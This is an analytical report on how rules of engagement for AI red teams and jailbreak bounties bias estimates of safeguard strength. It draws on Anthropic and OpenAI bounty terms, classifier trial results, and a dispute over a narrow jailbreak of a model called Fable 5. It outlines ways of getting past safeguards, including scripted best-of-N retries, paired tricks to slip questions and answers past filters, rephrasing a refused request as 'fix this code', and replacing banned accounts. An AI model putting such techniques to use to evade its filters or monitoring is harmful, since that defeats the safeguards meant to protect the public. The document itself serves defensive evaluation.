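# Rules of engagement for AI red teams: which limits on sanctioned testers hide real attack paths, and how to adjust the results

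## What rules of engagement are and how they can bias a red-team result

An AI red team is a group of people who attack an AI system with its developer's permission, to find its weak points before someone else exploits them. The practice comes from computer security, where a red team imitates a realistic adversary. The Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body whose members build the most capable AI models, applies the idea to those models as a structured search for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. Much of the work is fairly simple. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes it as attacking a model with many different prompts to see whether any draw out harmful content, then adding safeguards to close the gaps.

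Sanctioned testers have permission to attack an AI system. Some are contractors, some work for government institutes, and some take part in a bug bounty, which is a standing offer of payment to outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI, for instance, runs one bounty for security vulnerabilities and a second, public one for abuse and safety risks that would not count as security vulnerabilities. Sanctioned testers work under rules of engagement, which are written limits on what they may do, to which systems, by what means and for how long. The real misusers they stand in for want the harmful help itself and observe no such limits. A red-team result therefore depends on the rules as well as on the strength of the safeguards.

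What testers usually look for is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce content its developer's policy forbids. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. Someone with a serious project needs many answers, so developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, one technique that works reliably across a wide range of forbidden questions. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set a strict standard for the term. The technique must be automatic, or trivial for a person to carry out, and it must turn any question into an input that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold.)

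### The safeguards around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can add several safeguards around it. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical deployment that has most of the safeguards in common use.

| Layer | How it works in the example of Clymer and colleagues | What a misuser has to do about it |
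|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to turn down requests that might help with large-scale harm | Find a form of the request that the model answers |
| Input and output classifiers | Automatic filters screen every message and every answer, block the harmful ones and log the incident | Get both the question and the answer past the filters |
| Account enforcement | Repeated suspicious requests bring a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban; staff report the worst cases to the authorities | Avoid notice, or replace lost accounts |
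| Identity checks | The developer verifies who each user is, so a banned user struggles to open a new account | Obtain another identity or another person's account |
| Patching | Every 24 hours the developer retrains the model and the filters on newly discovered jailbreaks | Finish before the fix arrives, or find a new technique |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by what they protect. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep people from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards, such as patching, keep the other two kinds working as new attacks appear.

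An attack path has to get past every layer of defense, including those that limit how the misuser gains and keeps access. A prompt that draws out one answer but gets the user's account banned is a jailbreak, but it is of little use as a path for someone who needs fifty answers. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose measuring evasion effort as a curve for each tester, plotting the working time spent getting past the safeguards against the number of harmful requests fulfilled, with every answer graded from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).

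### Where the rules come from and why they exist

The term came to AI from penetration testing, in which security specialists attack an organization's computers at its request. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a template for the written agreement. The agreement lists the testers, their hours, the places they may attack from and the tools they may use. It also specifies which systems are in scope and which are on an "exclude list", which activities are allowed, how testers must handle data and when they must halt. Both sides sign it. According to the NIST glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, the agreement lets the team carry out the defined activities without seeking further permission, and some of those activities, such as breaking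 into a server, would otherwise violate the organization's own policies.

AI testing has adopted this practice unevenly. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the AI papers reported the pre-engagement stage, when the two sides would settle the rules. Companies may well do more than researchers write up, but the omission means that readers of a published AI red-team result often cannot tell what the testers were forbidden to do.

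There are good reasons for these limits, and the first is legal. An organization can authorize attacks only on what it controls. Scarfone and colleagues note that if someone else owns part of the network, that owner usually has to consent in writing too. By the same logic, a model developer cannot authorize a tester to use the login of a customer who never agreed to the test. Scarfone and colleagues advise consulting lawyers before any intrusive test.

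Rules of engagement are also meant to protect third parties. Penetration tests use real attacks on working systems, which sometimes break. Organizations therefore keep certain machines off limits, confine testing to quiet hours, or tell testers to stop before a step that would do damage. A hosted model serves other customers while testers attack it, so similar caution applies.

Dangerous information is a further concern, and a greater one with AI than with ordinary software. The findings of a penetration test are sensitive because they would help an intruder, but in a misuse test the model's answer may itself be hazardous. Some developers avoid this by using proxy questions, which resemble the dangerous ones in form but have harmless answers. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers may be able to find the answers to proxy questions elsewhere on the internet, which would make their task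 easier than that of a misuser who doesn't know the answer.

Finally, defenders need to tell testers from attackers, so Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording the network addresses from which the test will come. On a hosted model, defenders can identify testers by their registered accounts.

A rule can be fully justified on these grounds and still distort the result. Contractors shouldn't steal passwords to make a test realistic, but a contractor's failure to get in doesn't show whether an attacker who steals passwords would also fail.

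### Restrictions and privileges

The 2008 guide by Scarfone and colleagues already notes that tests can understate or overstate what a real attacker could do. Testers have limited time and organizations avoid disruptive techniques, while malicious attackers can take as long as they need and use whatever works. The guide also warns that if the same people test a network from the inside first and then from the outside, they bring knowledge to the outside test that no outsider would have, and the test loses validity.

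A restriction is a rule that forbids testers something a real misuser could do. It can hide an attack path and so make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Privileges, which testers have and a real misuser lacks, tend to make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

A small model shows why the two do not simply cancel. Sinha and colleagues assume, as security specialists generally do, that adversaries follow the path of least resistance. Let c(p) be the effort that path p costs a real misuser, and let c′(p) be what it costs a tester who enjoys some privileges, so that c′(p) is never larger than c(p). Then:

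- real effort = the minimum of c(p) over all the paths open to the misuser
- measured effort = the minimum of c′(p) over the paths the rules allow

Removing attack paths can only raise the minimum cost of an attack, and making paths cheaper can only lower it. When rules of engagement do both, the measured minimum may be higher or lower than the real one.

Suppose a misuser needs 200 hours to jailbreak a model, much of it spent replacing banned accounts, while a tester whom the developer never bans needs only 80. Suppose the rules also forbid testers from getting in through a stolen login. If a misuser can get a usable login with 30 hours of work, the easiest attack takes 30 hours, but the test result is 80. If the login takes 300 hours, the easiest attack is the 200-hour jailbreak, and the test result is still 80. The test makes the safeguards look too strong in the first case and too weak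 in the second, and the developer can't tell from the test data which case applies.

A programme with privileges and no relevant restrictions would give a lower bound on the misuser's effort. Clymer and colleagues aim for this when they ask that testers have access and resources equal to or greater than those of the misusers they model, who in their case are novices with less than $30,000. A programme with restrictions and no privileges would give an upper bound, provided that the testers were about as skilled as the misuser. Most programmes contain both, and their results are then neither. (The model also takes for granted that a misuser finds the cheapest path. Many won't, so the minimum is best read as the cautious case.)

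Even a design that aims for a clean lower bound ends up mixed. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, testers may attempt the harmful requests in any order and pick the easiest ones, while a real project needs particular answers in a particular sequence. Testers also see their score after every submission. They keep their accounts even when they would have been banned, because testers who keep getting banned spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results become erratic. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score, and a separate team works out how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

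Patching needs a similar adjustment. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests in one sitting, whereas a misuser might get only a few answers before the next daily update blocks it. Clymer and colleagues would therefore run the update every 24 hours or after a set number of fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

All of these are privileges, and the scheme corrects for some of them and accepts the rest as a margin of caution. The restriction is harder to handle. Clymer and colleagues would give testers a cash budget to buy jailbreaks on black markets, but some ways round the identity checks are illegal, and for those the scheme relies on expert judgement. That is probably the best substitute available, but it means the estimate rests on opinion where a determined criminal has the largest advantage over the testers. The scheme is a worked proposal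 for a hypothetical developer, so there are no results to show how far off such judgements would be.

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), generous privileges can partly make up for missing paths in tests of what a model is able to do. The paper calls it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats, but says evaluators have better grounds for confidence if they hold advantages that malicious actors lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). This holds only if nobody steals the model's parameters, since a thief would have the same advantages. The argument applies poorly to tests of safeguards, because freedom from bans makes the jailbreak path easier to explore but provides no information about the stolen login.

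Some rules both restrict testers and give them privileges, so a list that separates the two should include these rules under both. For example, requiring testers to use registered accounts restricts them because they can't spread suspicious requests over many accounts, as a misuser could. But the same rule gives them a privilege if the developer exempts registered accounts from bans. Scarfone and colleagues mention that administrators may similarly set their monitoring tools to ignore traffic from testers' known addresses.

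### An invented case

A developer hires fifty contractors for twenty hours each to look for a universal jailbreak. Each contractor gets one registered account, which the developer will not ban. The rules forbid using anyone else's credentials. After a combined 1,000 hours, nobody has found one.

The absence of a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing is evidence about the permitted path. If every hour carried the same independent chance of success, a rate above about 3 successes per 1,000 hours would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. The result therefore suggests that people as skilled as these contractors would need an average of about 330 hours or more per universal jailbreak. The exemption from bans strengthens the finding, because a misuser would also have had to keep finding accounts. The twenty-hour limit weakens it, because people improve with practice,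 and one person who persists for 1,000 hours may get further than fifty people who each stop after twenty.

Suppose the developer also offers verified biologists a version with looser filters, similar to an arrangement Clymer and colleagues mention for university virologists. A misuser who takes over one of those accounts faces weaker classifiers and an identity check that the account's owner has already passed. The contractors spent no time on this path because the rules forbade it. Their results would have been the same whether a takeover takes an hour or a year, so they give no evidence about which is closer to the truth. Another ten thousand hours of testing under the same rules would make the estimate for the permitted path about eleven times tighter, but would not improve the estimate for account takeover.

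## Listing the rules a programme sets

Anyone judging a real red-team result has to find the rules behind it first, and developers rarely publish them in one place. They spread them over an announcement, a help page, an application form and a policy on a bounty platform, and they revise them when a new model comes out. It helps to collect all of these pages, note the date of each, and copy every sentence that limits or helps the tester under one of six heads:

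- identity and accounts: who may take part, under what name, and with how many accounts
- model and product: which version is in scope, and through which app or interface
- permitted methods: what testers may do to get past the safeguards, and what they may not
- success: what a tester has to show, and what the developer pays for it
- time: when testing starts and ends, and whether the target changes meanwhile
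- secrecy: what testers may tell each other and the public

Where the developer does not address a point, the entry should read "not stated". Silence may not mean permission. For example, the developer may forbid the activity in its general terms of use, or it may have told accepted testers the rule in private. When Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, opened a bounty in May 2025, it promised selected participants detailed instructions beyond what it had announced. An assessor with access to the developer can ask about the point; otherwise, the assessment should treat it as unknown.

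### The 2026 terms of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, describes the company's ongoing search for universal jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these filters on artificial examples generated from written principles about allowed and forbidden content. Accepted applicants join through HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies, and must use their HackerOne email alias to open an account on the Claude Console, Anthropic's developer site. Anthropic then gives them free use of a model alias, a separate name under which they reach its latest model with the live classifiers in place. Testers receive a shared set of harmful biological questions, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

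In the spring, OpenAI set narrower terms in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which covered only GPT-5.5 in the coding application Codex Desktop. To win $25,000, a tester had to be the first to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme that starts with GPT-5.6. It doubled the reward to $50,000 for both models and confirmed that testing of GPT-5.5 would end on 27 July.

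| Head | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | OpenAI, ongoing programme, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and accounts | Application; HackerOne alias; Console account; number of accounts and treatment of bans not stated | Vetted list or application; account rules not stated | Application; existing ChatGPT account; number of accounts and treatment of bans not stated |
| Model and product | Alias with the model and classifiers of the latest, most advanced release | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop only | GPT-5.6 after 27 July; product not stated |
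| Permitted methods | Jailbreaks of the classifiers; technical flaws go to another channel; automated tools not stated | One prompt, starting from a clean chat; automated tools not stated | Not stated |
| Success | Universal and detailed answers to a shared biological question set; up to $35,000 | All five questions without prompting moderation; $25,000 to the first; smaller awards possible | A universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined biosafety challenge; number of questions not stated; $50,000 |
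| Time | Ongoing | Applications 23 April to 22 June; testing to 27 July | Ongoing |
| Secrecy | Non-disclosure agreement; testers may reveal only that the programme exists and that they take part | Non-disclosure agreement on prompts, answers, findings and communications | Non-disclosure agreement |

Some entries belong under more than one head. "One prompt" and "a clean chat" define success for OpenAI, but they also forbid a method, because a tester can't lead the model step by step through a long earlier conversation and count the result. The same goes for moderation. A misuser who gets an answer and a warning still has the answer, whereas the tester has failed. (OpenAI does not define "prompting moderation" in these terms, so whether a silent flag would count is another gap.)

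The July announcement has more gaps than the April terms. It does not specify whether GPT-5.6 faces the same five questions in the same product. OpenAI promises to tell its researchers about later scope changes, so people outside the programme may not learn which model is now being tested. Anthropic's alias follows its newest model, and Anthropic does not say whether testers may also work on the older models it still sells.

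Comparing a programme's current terms with earlier ones can reveal changes that nobody announced. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions and offered a second prize of $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten with several prompts. The GPT-5.5 terms (2026) set five questions and offer no prize for using several prompts. A success in 2026 would therefore show less breadth than one in 2025, and testers now have less reason to collect several partial techniques.

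### What Anthropic's trials found

Anthropic has published more about its results than about its rules. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's first trial, in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each participant received ten forbidden questions, could use any jailbreaking technique, and could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten questions, and nobody found one. The prototype also refused many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so the trial tested a stricter filter than the company thought practical to deploy.

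A public challenge followed from 3 to 10 February 2025, with an updated filter and eight questions about chemical weapons. It drew 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. The system withstood them for five days. Four participants cleared all eight questions on the sixth and seventh days, one with a technique that Anthropic judged universal and another with a borderline one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

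Anthropic listed two ways in which the challenge was easier than real misuse. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of patching them as it normally would. Both are privileges, so the single universal jailbreak overstates what a misuser could have done in seven days. But it also shows that the clean result of the first trial did not carry over to a deployable filter and a larger crowd.

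*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all at Anthropic, 2026) reports how long testers worked in later rounds. They attacked several generations of the filter, with eight questions each time. Against the older design, they found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 self-reported hours each. Against a newer one that reads each answer together with the question, they found one after 100 hours. They found none against the final design in more than 1,700 combined hours.

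### One technique for every question

All of these programmes look for universal jailbreaks, which affects how many successes they count. In the week-long February 2025 challenge, the count is 339 if success means passing the first question, four if it means passing all eight, and one if it means passing all eight with a clearly universal technique. Anthropic also reports 339 participants, so its participant figure may leave out people who failed at the start.

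The difference between four winning teams and one universal jailbreak matters most. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms that two of the four teams passed every level with several separate jailbreaks. Someone misusing the model could have got all eight answers the same way, even though Anthropic's guidelines classed the method as non-universal.

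Cunningham and colleagues report a looser measure alongside the strict one. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. On the older design, testers found 13 of these and four attacks that answered all eight questions. On the first design that read question and answer together, they found two and one respectively. On a cheaper successor, they found five high-risk vulnerabilities but no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. The strict measure alone would have left out these five vulnerabilities, which a patient misuser might have used as starting points.

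Whether narrow jailbreaks are worth a misuser's time depends on how many answers he needs. Let U be the hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak, v the average hours to find a narrow one for a single question, and n the number of answers needed. Narrow jailbreaks are faster when n × v < U. If U is 100 hours, as it was for the one universal jailbreak of the question-and-answer filter, and v is 10 hours, narrow jailbreaks are faster for anyone who needs fewer than ten answers. The 10 hours is an invented figure, and the programmes above don't report v, since they pay mainly for universal jailbreaks. Failed attempts also raise the chance of a ban, which would increase v.

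The criterion therefore fits some kinds of harm better than others. Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and a misuser stuck on several of them needs broad help. In computer crime, one working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) can be enough.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-known dispute over a narrow jailbreak concerned computer security. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. In a bounty before the release, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak (Insurance Journal, 2026). On 12 June the US government placed both models under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off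 for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, described the cause as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It added that government institutes, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours and that none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

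Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes her account on his blog. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code", and the researchers then turned its output into test scripts by hand, in several steps. Moussouris regards all of this as normal defensive work.

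The jailbreak was narrow, so a search for universal jailbreaks would not have counted it. But the first-hand sources don't show that it would have been enough for a misuser. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It classed the finding as minor, a step below narrow jailbreaks that unlock something harmful, saying the technique had only reached requests that the filters block as a precaution. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that reading, but Moussouris agrees with it, and the government's letter gave no specifics to weigh against it.

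The case is better evidence that a universal-jailbreak result settles little. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, yet a government acted on a narrow one three days after release, and the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was.

Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores breadth, capability gain (how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools), ease of weaponization (how much work remains before an attack) and discoverability (how easily an attacker could obtain the technique). A finding with no capability gain gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores, and on Anthropic's account the Amazon finding would probably get that rating. But assessors may raise the rating of a narrow and unreliable technique if it produces something severe enough, such as a new and hard-to-find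 critical vulnerability in widely used software.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before its disclosure would have given an attacker something no other tool offered, but finding it now gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects it. A rule that counts only universal jailbreaks would treat the two cases alike.

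Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The announcement invites "potential cyber jailbreaks" and does not require them to be universal. It gives no reward, account rule or closing date, so most of the six headings would read "not stated".

### Testing that ends while attackers go on

A fixed window cuts off the slowest discoveries, which may be the ones that matter. Anthropic's February 2025 challenge ran for seven days, and all four successes came in the last two. If it had run for five, Anthropic would have reported that nobody cleared all eight questions. An eighth or ninth day might have brought more successes.

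That cluster has other explanations besides time. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, so some of the late successes may be due more to money than to practice. It also helped that the classifiers didn't change, because participants could build on whatever had worked earlier in the week. A misuser facing regular patches would not have had that advantage.

Average effort comes to about 16 hours per participant in the first trial and about 11 in the February challenge. Cunningham and colleagues report 27 and 100 hours for the universal jailbreaks their testers found on later systems. The comparison is rough because the systems differ and a few enthusiasts probably did most of the work. Still, the average participant in either event would have stopped well short of the hours those later testers needed.

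Under OpenAI's dates for GPT-5.5, a tester who joined on the first day had 95 days, while one who applied on the last day for applications had at most five weeks, less the time OpenAI took to decide. Both companies now run ongoing programmes with no closing date, but testing of a particular model can still end. OpenAI stopped testing GPT-5.5 on 27 July, and if customers could still use the model after that, misusers could keep attacking it after bounty testers had stopped.

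Rule writers can reduce this problem by recording when each success came and how many hours the finder had spent. Successes bunched at the end, as in February 2025, suggest the window was too short. Reporting the hours of the most persistent testers is also more useful than reporting only a total, because 1,700 hours could mean 17 people who each worked for 100 hours or 170 who each gave up after ten.

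Even a long window may not be enough if the programme attracts the wrong people. In a footnote on the more efficient successor design, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty testers had found none that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. The footnote doesn't separate the effects of skill, hours and tools, but if bounty testers had less of any of these, that could be a restriction in practice.

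### Non-disclosure and the pooling of methods

Anthropic's testers may not reveal any jailbreak outside the programme without consent, even one that the company has already fixed. They also may not disclose the questions, details of the classifiers or the names of other participants. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Such rules are meant to keep jailbreaks from people who would misuse them. Anthropic's severity scale reflects the same concern, giving the top score for discoverability to a technique that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

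The drawback is that testers can't easily build on each other's work, while misusers can. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media and forums, and its March 2026 terms list a central channel for such reports among the programme's aims. These policies show that the company expects methods to circulate. We can't tell from them how many good methods do, and people who sell a working jailbreak have reasons to keep it off public forums.

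Pooling findings matters most when a jailbreak needs several parts. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks in which testers sometimes needed one trick to get a question past the filter and another to disguise the answer. Suppose that each of fifty testers has a 10% chance of finding the first trick and an independent 10% chance of finding the second, and that any first trick works with any second.

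- If the testers work alone, each has a 1% chance of holding both, and the chance that at least one of the fifty does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.
- If they share everything, the programme succeeds when somebody finds each trick, with probability (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)², or about 99%.

Real tricks don't combine as neatly as the model assumes, and testers who share ideas also tend to copy each other, so the true gap between isolated and collaborating testers is smaller. But the model still shows that fifty isolated testers are a poor substitute for fifty who share ideas. The only clearly universal jailbreak in the February 2025 challenge came from a team of two, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it by itself.

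The terms leave some room for cooperation. OpenAI's 2025 bounty mentioned teams and collaborators. Anthropic forbids testers to take jailbreaks "outside of the Program", which might allow exchange inside it, though the company doesn't say whether testers have a way to talk to one another. Paying only the first finder, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, gives testers a reason to keep quiet even where the rules let them talk. A developer could keep its agreement and lose much less by sharing fixed or partial techniques with all accepted testers and rewarding those who improve on them.

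Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. OpenAI's July announcement raised the reward without saying whether anyone had won the earlier one.

### Jailbreaks in one programme, bans in another

A complete attack path includes keeping an account as well as finding a jailbreak, but the companies handle the two in separate programmes.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks but accepts reports on what OpenAI calls account and platform integrity, including ways to evade restrictions, suspensions and bans. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* adds that OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns for jailbreaks on particular harms, and sends flaws that give users access beyond their permissions to a separate Security Bug Bounty. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework*, a 2026 post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal,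 points out that the Security Bug Bounty also excludes jailbreaks from the ChatGPT flaws it accepts.

Anthropic similarly separates jailbreaks from technical flaws. Its jailbreak programme sends technical flaws to a separate disclosure channel, and the May 2026 policy for its security bounty puts jailbreaks out of scope. That policy also excludes account takeovers, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and compromises that involve an insider.

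| Programme | Jailbreaks | Evading bans | Technical flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Model Safety | Yes, if universal and biological | Not stated | No |
| Anthropic, security | No | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI, bio bounty | Yes, if universal and biological | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Safety | No | Yes | Access flaws go to the security programme |
| OpenAI, Security | No | Goes to the safety programme | Yes |

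The rewards differ as well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that an exceptional security finding can earn up to $172,000, more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak. The rewards are for different kinds of finding, but the gap may affect which kind a skilled tester chooses to work on.

None of these published terms requires a tester to do both. OpenAI comes closest by requiring that a winning prompt not trigger moderation, which makes avoiding some detection part of success. Anthropic lists testing its monitoring systems among the aims of its jailbreak programme, but does not state what happens to a tester whom the monitoring catches. A combined report might still be accepted, since SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI considers other flaws in its safety programme case by case if they give a direct path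 to user harm. For Fable 5, Anthropic also used government and private testers, but its statements don't describe the rules they worked under, so the answer for those tests is "not stated".

The division between programmes hides at least one attack path. Suppose a jailbreak works but triggers an alarm on every third question, and a misuser has a cheap way to replace banned accounts. OpenAI's jailbreak terms for GPT-5.5 would exclude the technique because it prompts moderation. The safety programme would pay for the account trick but not the jailbreak. Each programme could correctly report that it had found no complete route to the forbidden answers, even though a misuser could reach them by combining the two techniques.

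## Deciding whether a rule removes a path that a real misuser would take

Which rules matter depends on who the misuser is. A rule against buying jailbreaks may hide the easiest way in for an attacker who has $30,000 and knows a seller, but it hides nothing if the attacker has no money. An assessor should therefore begin with an attacker profile, which describes the misuser's skill, money, time and willingness to break the law. The AI Security Institute similarly advises that when developers state what their safeguards must achieve, they should ideally add which threat actors they have in mind and what they are assuming.

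### Three attackers

Clymer and colleagues model a novice, or "lone wolf", as one person with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. They count a project as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, because they assume nobody could cause large-scale harm faster by the route they consider. They expect novices to differ in how long they keep trying beyond that minimum.

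The novice lacks experience only in the field of the harm. Someone who knows nothing about virology may still be a good programmer, so a profile should describe skill at getting past safeguards separately from skill at causing the harm. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards, who should be better at this than most novices.

An organized criminal group has a bigger budget and can also divide the work, with one person obtaining accounts while another writes prompts. Its members are rarely deterred because a method is illegal. They probably also want different help. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, draft guidelines, 2025) notes that a criminal organization and a state might use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways, and treats them as distinct threat profiles.

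A state has its own specialists, so it may gain little from a model that explains what they already know. It is also best placed to steal the model's parameters or recruit an insider, after which the hosted version's safeguards no longer constrain it. The AI Security Institute's principles do not cover model theft. A test of hosted safeguards is therefore weak evidence about a state, whatever rules the testers followed.

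| | Novice | Organized criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Little in the field of the harm; skill with software varies | Experienced in some crimes; can hire | Specialists in most fields |
| Money | Under $30,000 | As much as the expected profit justifies | Rarely the limit |
| Time | More than two weeks, perhaps months | Until a cheaper crime looks better | Years |
| Illegal methods | Willing, but may lack the contacts | Routine | Little fear of prosecution at home |
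| Likely access | Ordinary accounts | Many accounts, some stolen | Any, including stolen parameters |

The novice's budget, inexperience and two weeks come from Clymer and colleagues. The other entries are working assumptions, which an assessor should replace with evidence where it exists.

A red team that adopts the novice profile also assumes that the model would not add serious risk by helping anyone else. The safety case of Clymer and colleagues includes the premise that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route, and it relies on experts' reading of capability tests to support this. If a criminal group could do comparable damage with the same model, even a flawless test against novices would not reveal it.

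### Four questions for each rule

With one profile in mind, the assessor can put four questions to each rule that forbids testers something:

1. Would this attacker do the forbidden thing, judging by real cases?
2. Would doing it lead to the same harmful help?
3. Is that path untested elsewhere?
4. Is it cheaper for this attacker than the paths in scope?

A rule calls for a correction only if a real attacker would take the path it forbids, the path gives the same help, it takes less effort than every path the testers were allowed to try, and no other team has already measured it. The first three conditions follow from treating real effort as the effort the easiest path takes, because a forbidden path can lower that figure only if it meets all three. If another team has measured the path, the developer can use that measurement instead of guessing.

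Court records and AI developers can both provide evidence of what attackers do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that AI companies increasingly publish threat-intelligence reports. These reports cover only the misusers a company noticed, so they probably understate methods that are good at avoiding notice. The cases also have to match the misuser profile being tested, since a state's espionage campaign is poor evidence of what a lone novice would do.

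Fewer rules hide a real attack path than one might expect, because some of the paths they block don't lead to the same harmful help. Suppose a programme forbids testers to attack an older model that the developer still sells. The older model may be easier to jailbreak, but if it knows much less, a misuser who switches to it gets worse answers, so the rule doesn't hide a path to the same help.

A path counts as tested elsewhere only if the other test covered the same model and safeguards, with attackers of about the same ability. Clymer and colleagues, for example, have a separate team test account bans, so the results of their main test need no further correction for a rule against evading bans.

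The effort an untested path would take is usually the hardest thing to judge, because nobody has measured it, but a range is often enough. If even the lowest plausible estimate is above the effort that testers needed on the permitted paths, the answer is "no". If the range includes that figure, the answer is "unknown", and the rule should stay on the list as an open point. One clear "no" settles the matter, so it makes sense to start with the easiest question.

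A real attack path may break several rules at once. Each of those rules can look harmless if the assessor assumes that the attacker obeys the others, so the assessor should judge every rule as if the attacker were bound by none of them.

### A ban on automated querying

Anthropic and OpenAI do not say in their published bounty terms whether testers may use automated tools. Other programmes may forbid them, for instance because large numbers of scripted requests can slow the service for paying customers.

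Automation matters because some jailbreaks work by repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, a script repeatedly sends the same request with small random changes, such as scrambled capital letters, until one version gets through. Clymer and colleagues list this among the versatile techniques that work on many public models. The experts outside the bounty whom Cunningham and colleagues mention also used automated tools.

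Take a programme that bans scripts, and suppose its testers needed 80 hours to get past the safeguards by hand. Let s be the hours needed to write the script, N the number of requests it sends before it succeeds, b the number of blocked requests an account survives before the developer bans it, and h the hours needed to obtain another account. If nearly all the requests are blocked, then roughly:

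effort by script = s + (N ÷ b) × h

With invented values of 20 hours for the script, 5,000 requests and 25 blocked requests per account, the attacker uses up 200 accounts. The script is faster than the manual route only if each new account takes less than 18 minutes to obtain. A novice who has to get around identity checks might need five hours per account, for a total of 1,020 hours including the script. A criminal group that obtains accounts in bulk might need six minutes per account, for a total of 40 hours.

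| Question | Novice who wants biological help | Criminal group that wants code for break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Would they do it? | Plausible, since another AI model could write the script; real cases needed | Likely, since computer criminals automate much of their work |
| Same harmful help? | Uncertain: a script can detect a refusal but not a wrong laboratory instruction | Yes: a script can run the code and see whether it works |
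| Untested elsewhere? | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption |
| Cheaper? | No: 1,020 hours against 80 | Yes: 40 hours against 80 |
| Correction needed? | No | Yes |

The novice's result depends heavily on the developer's enforcement. If an account survived 1,000 blocked requests, the novice would need only five accounts and 45 hours, and the answer on cost would change to yes. It would also change if the novice could buy verified accounts without much searching, because $30,000 buys 200 at $150 each.

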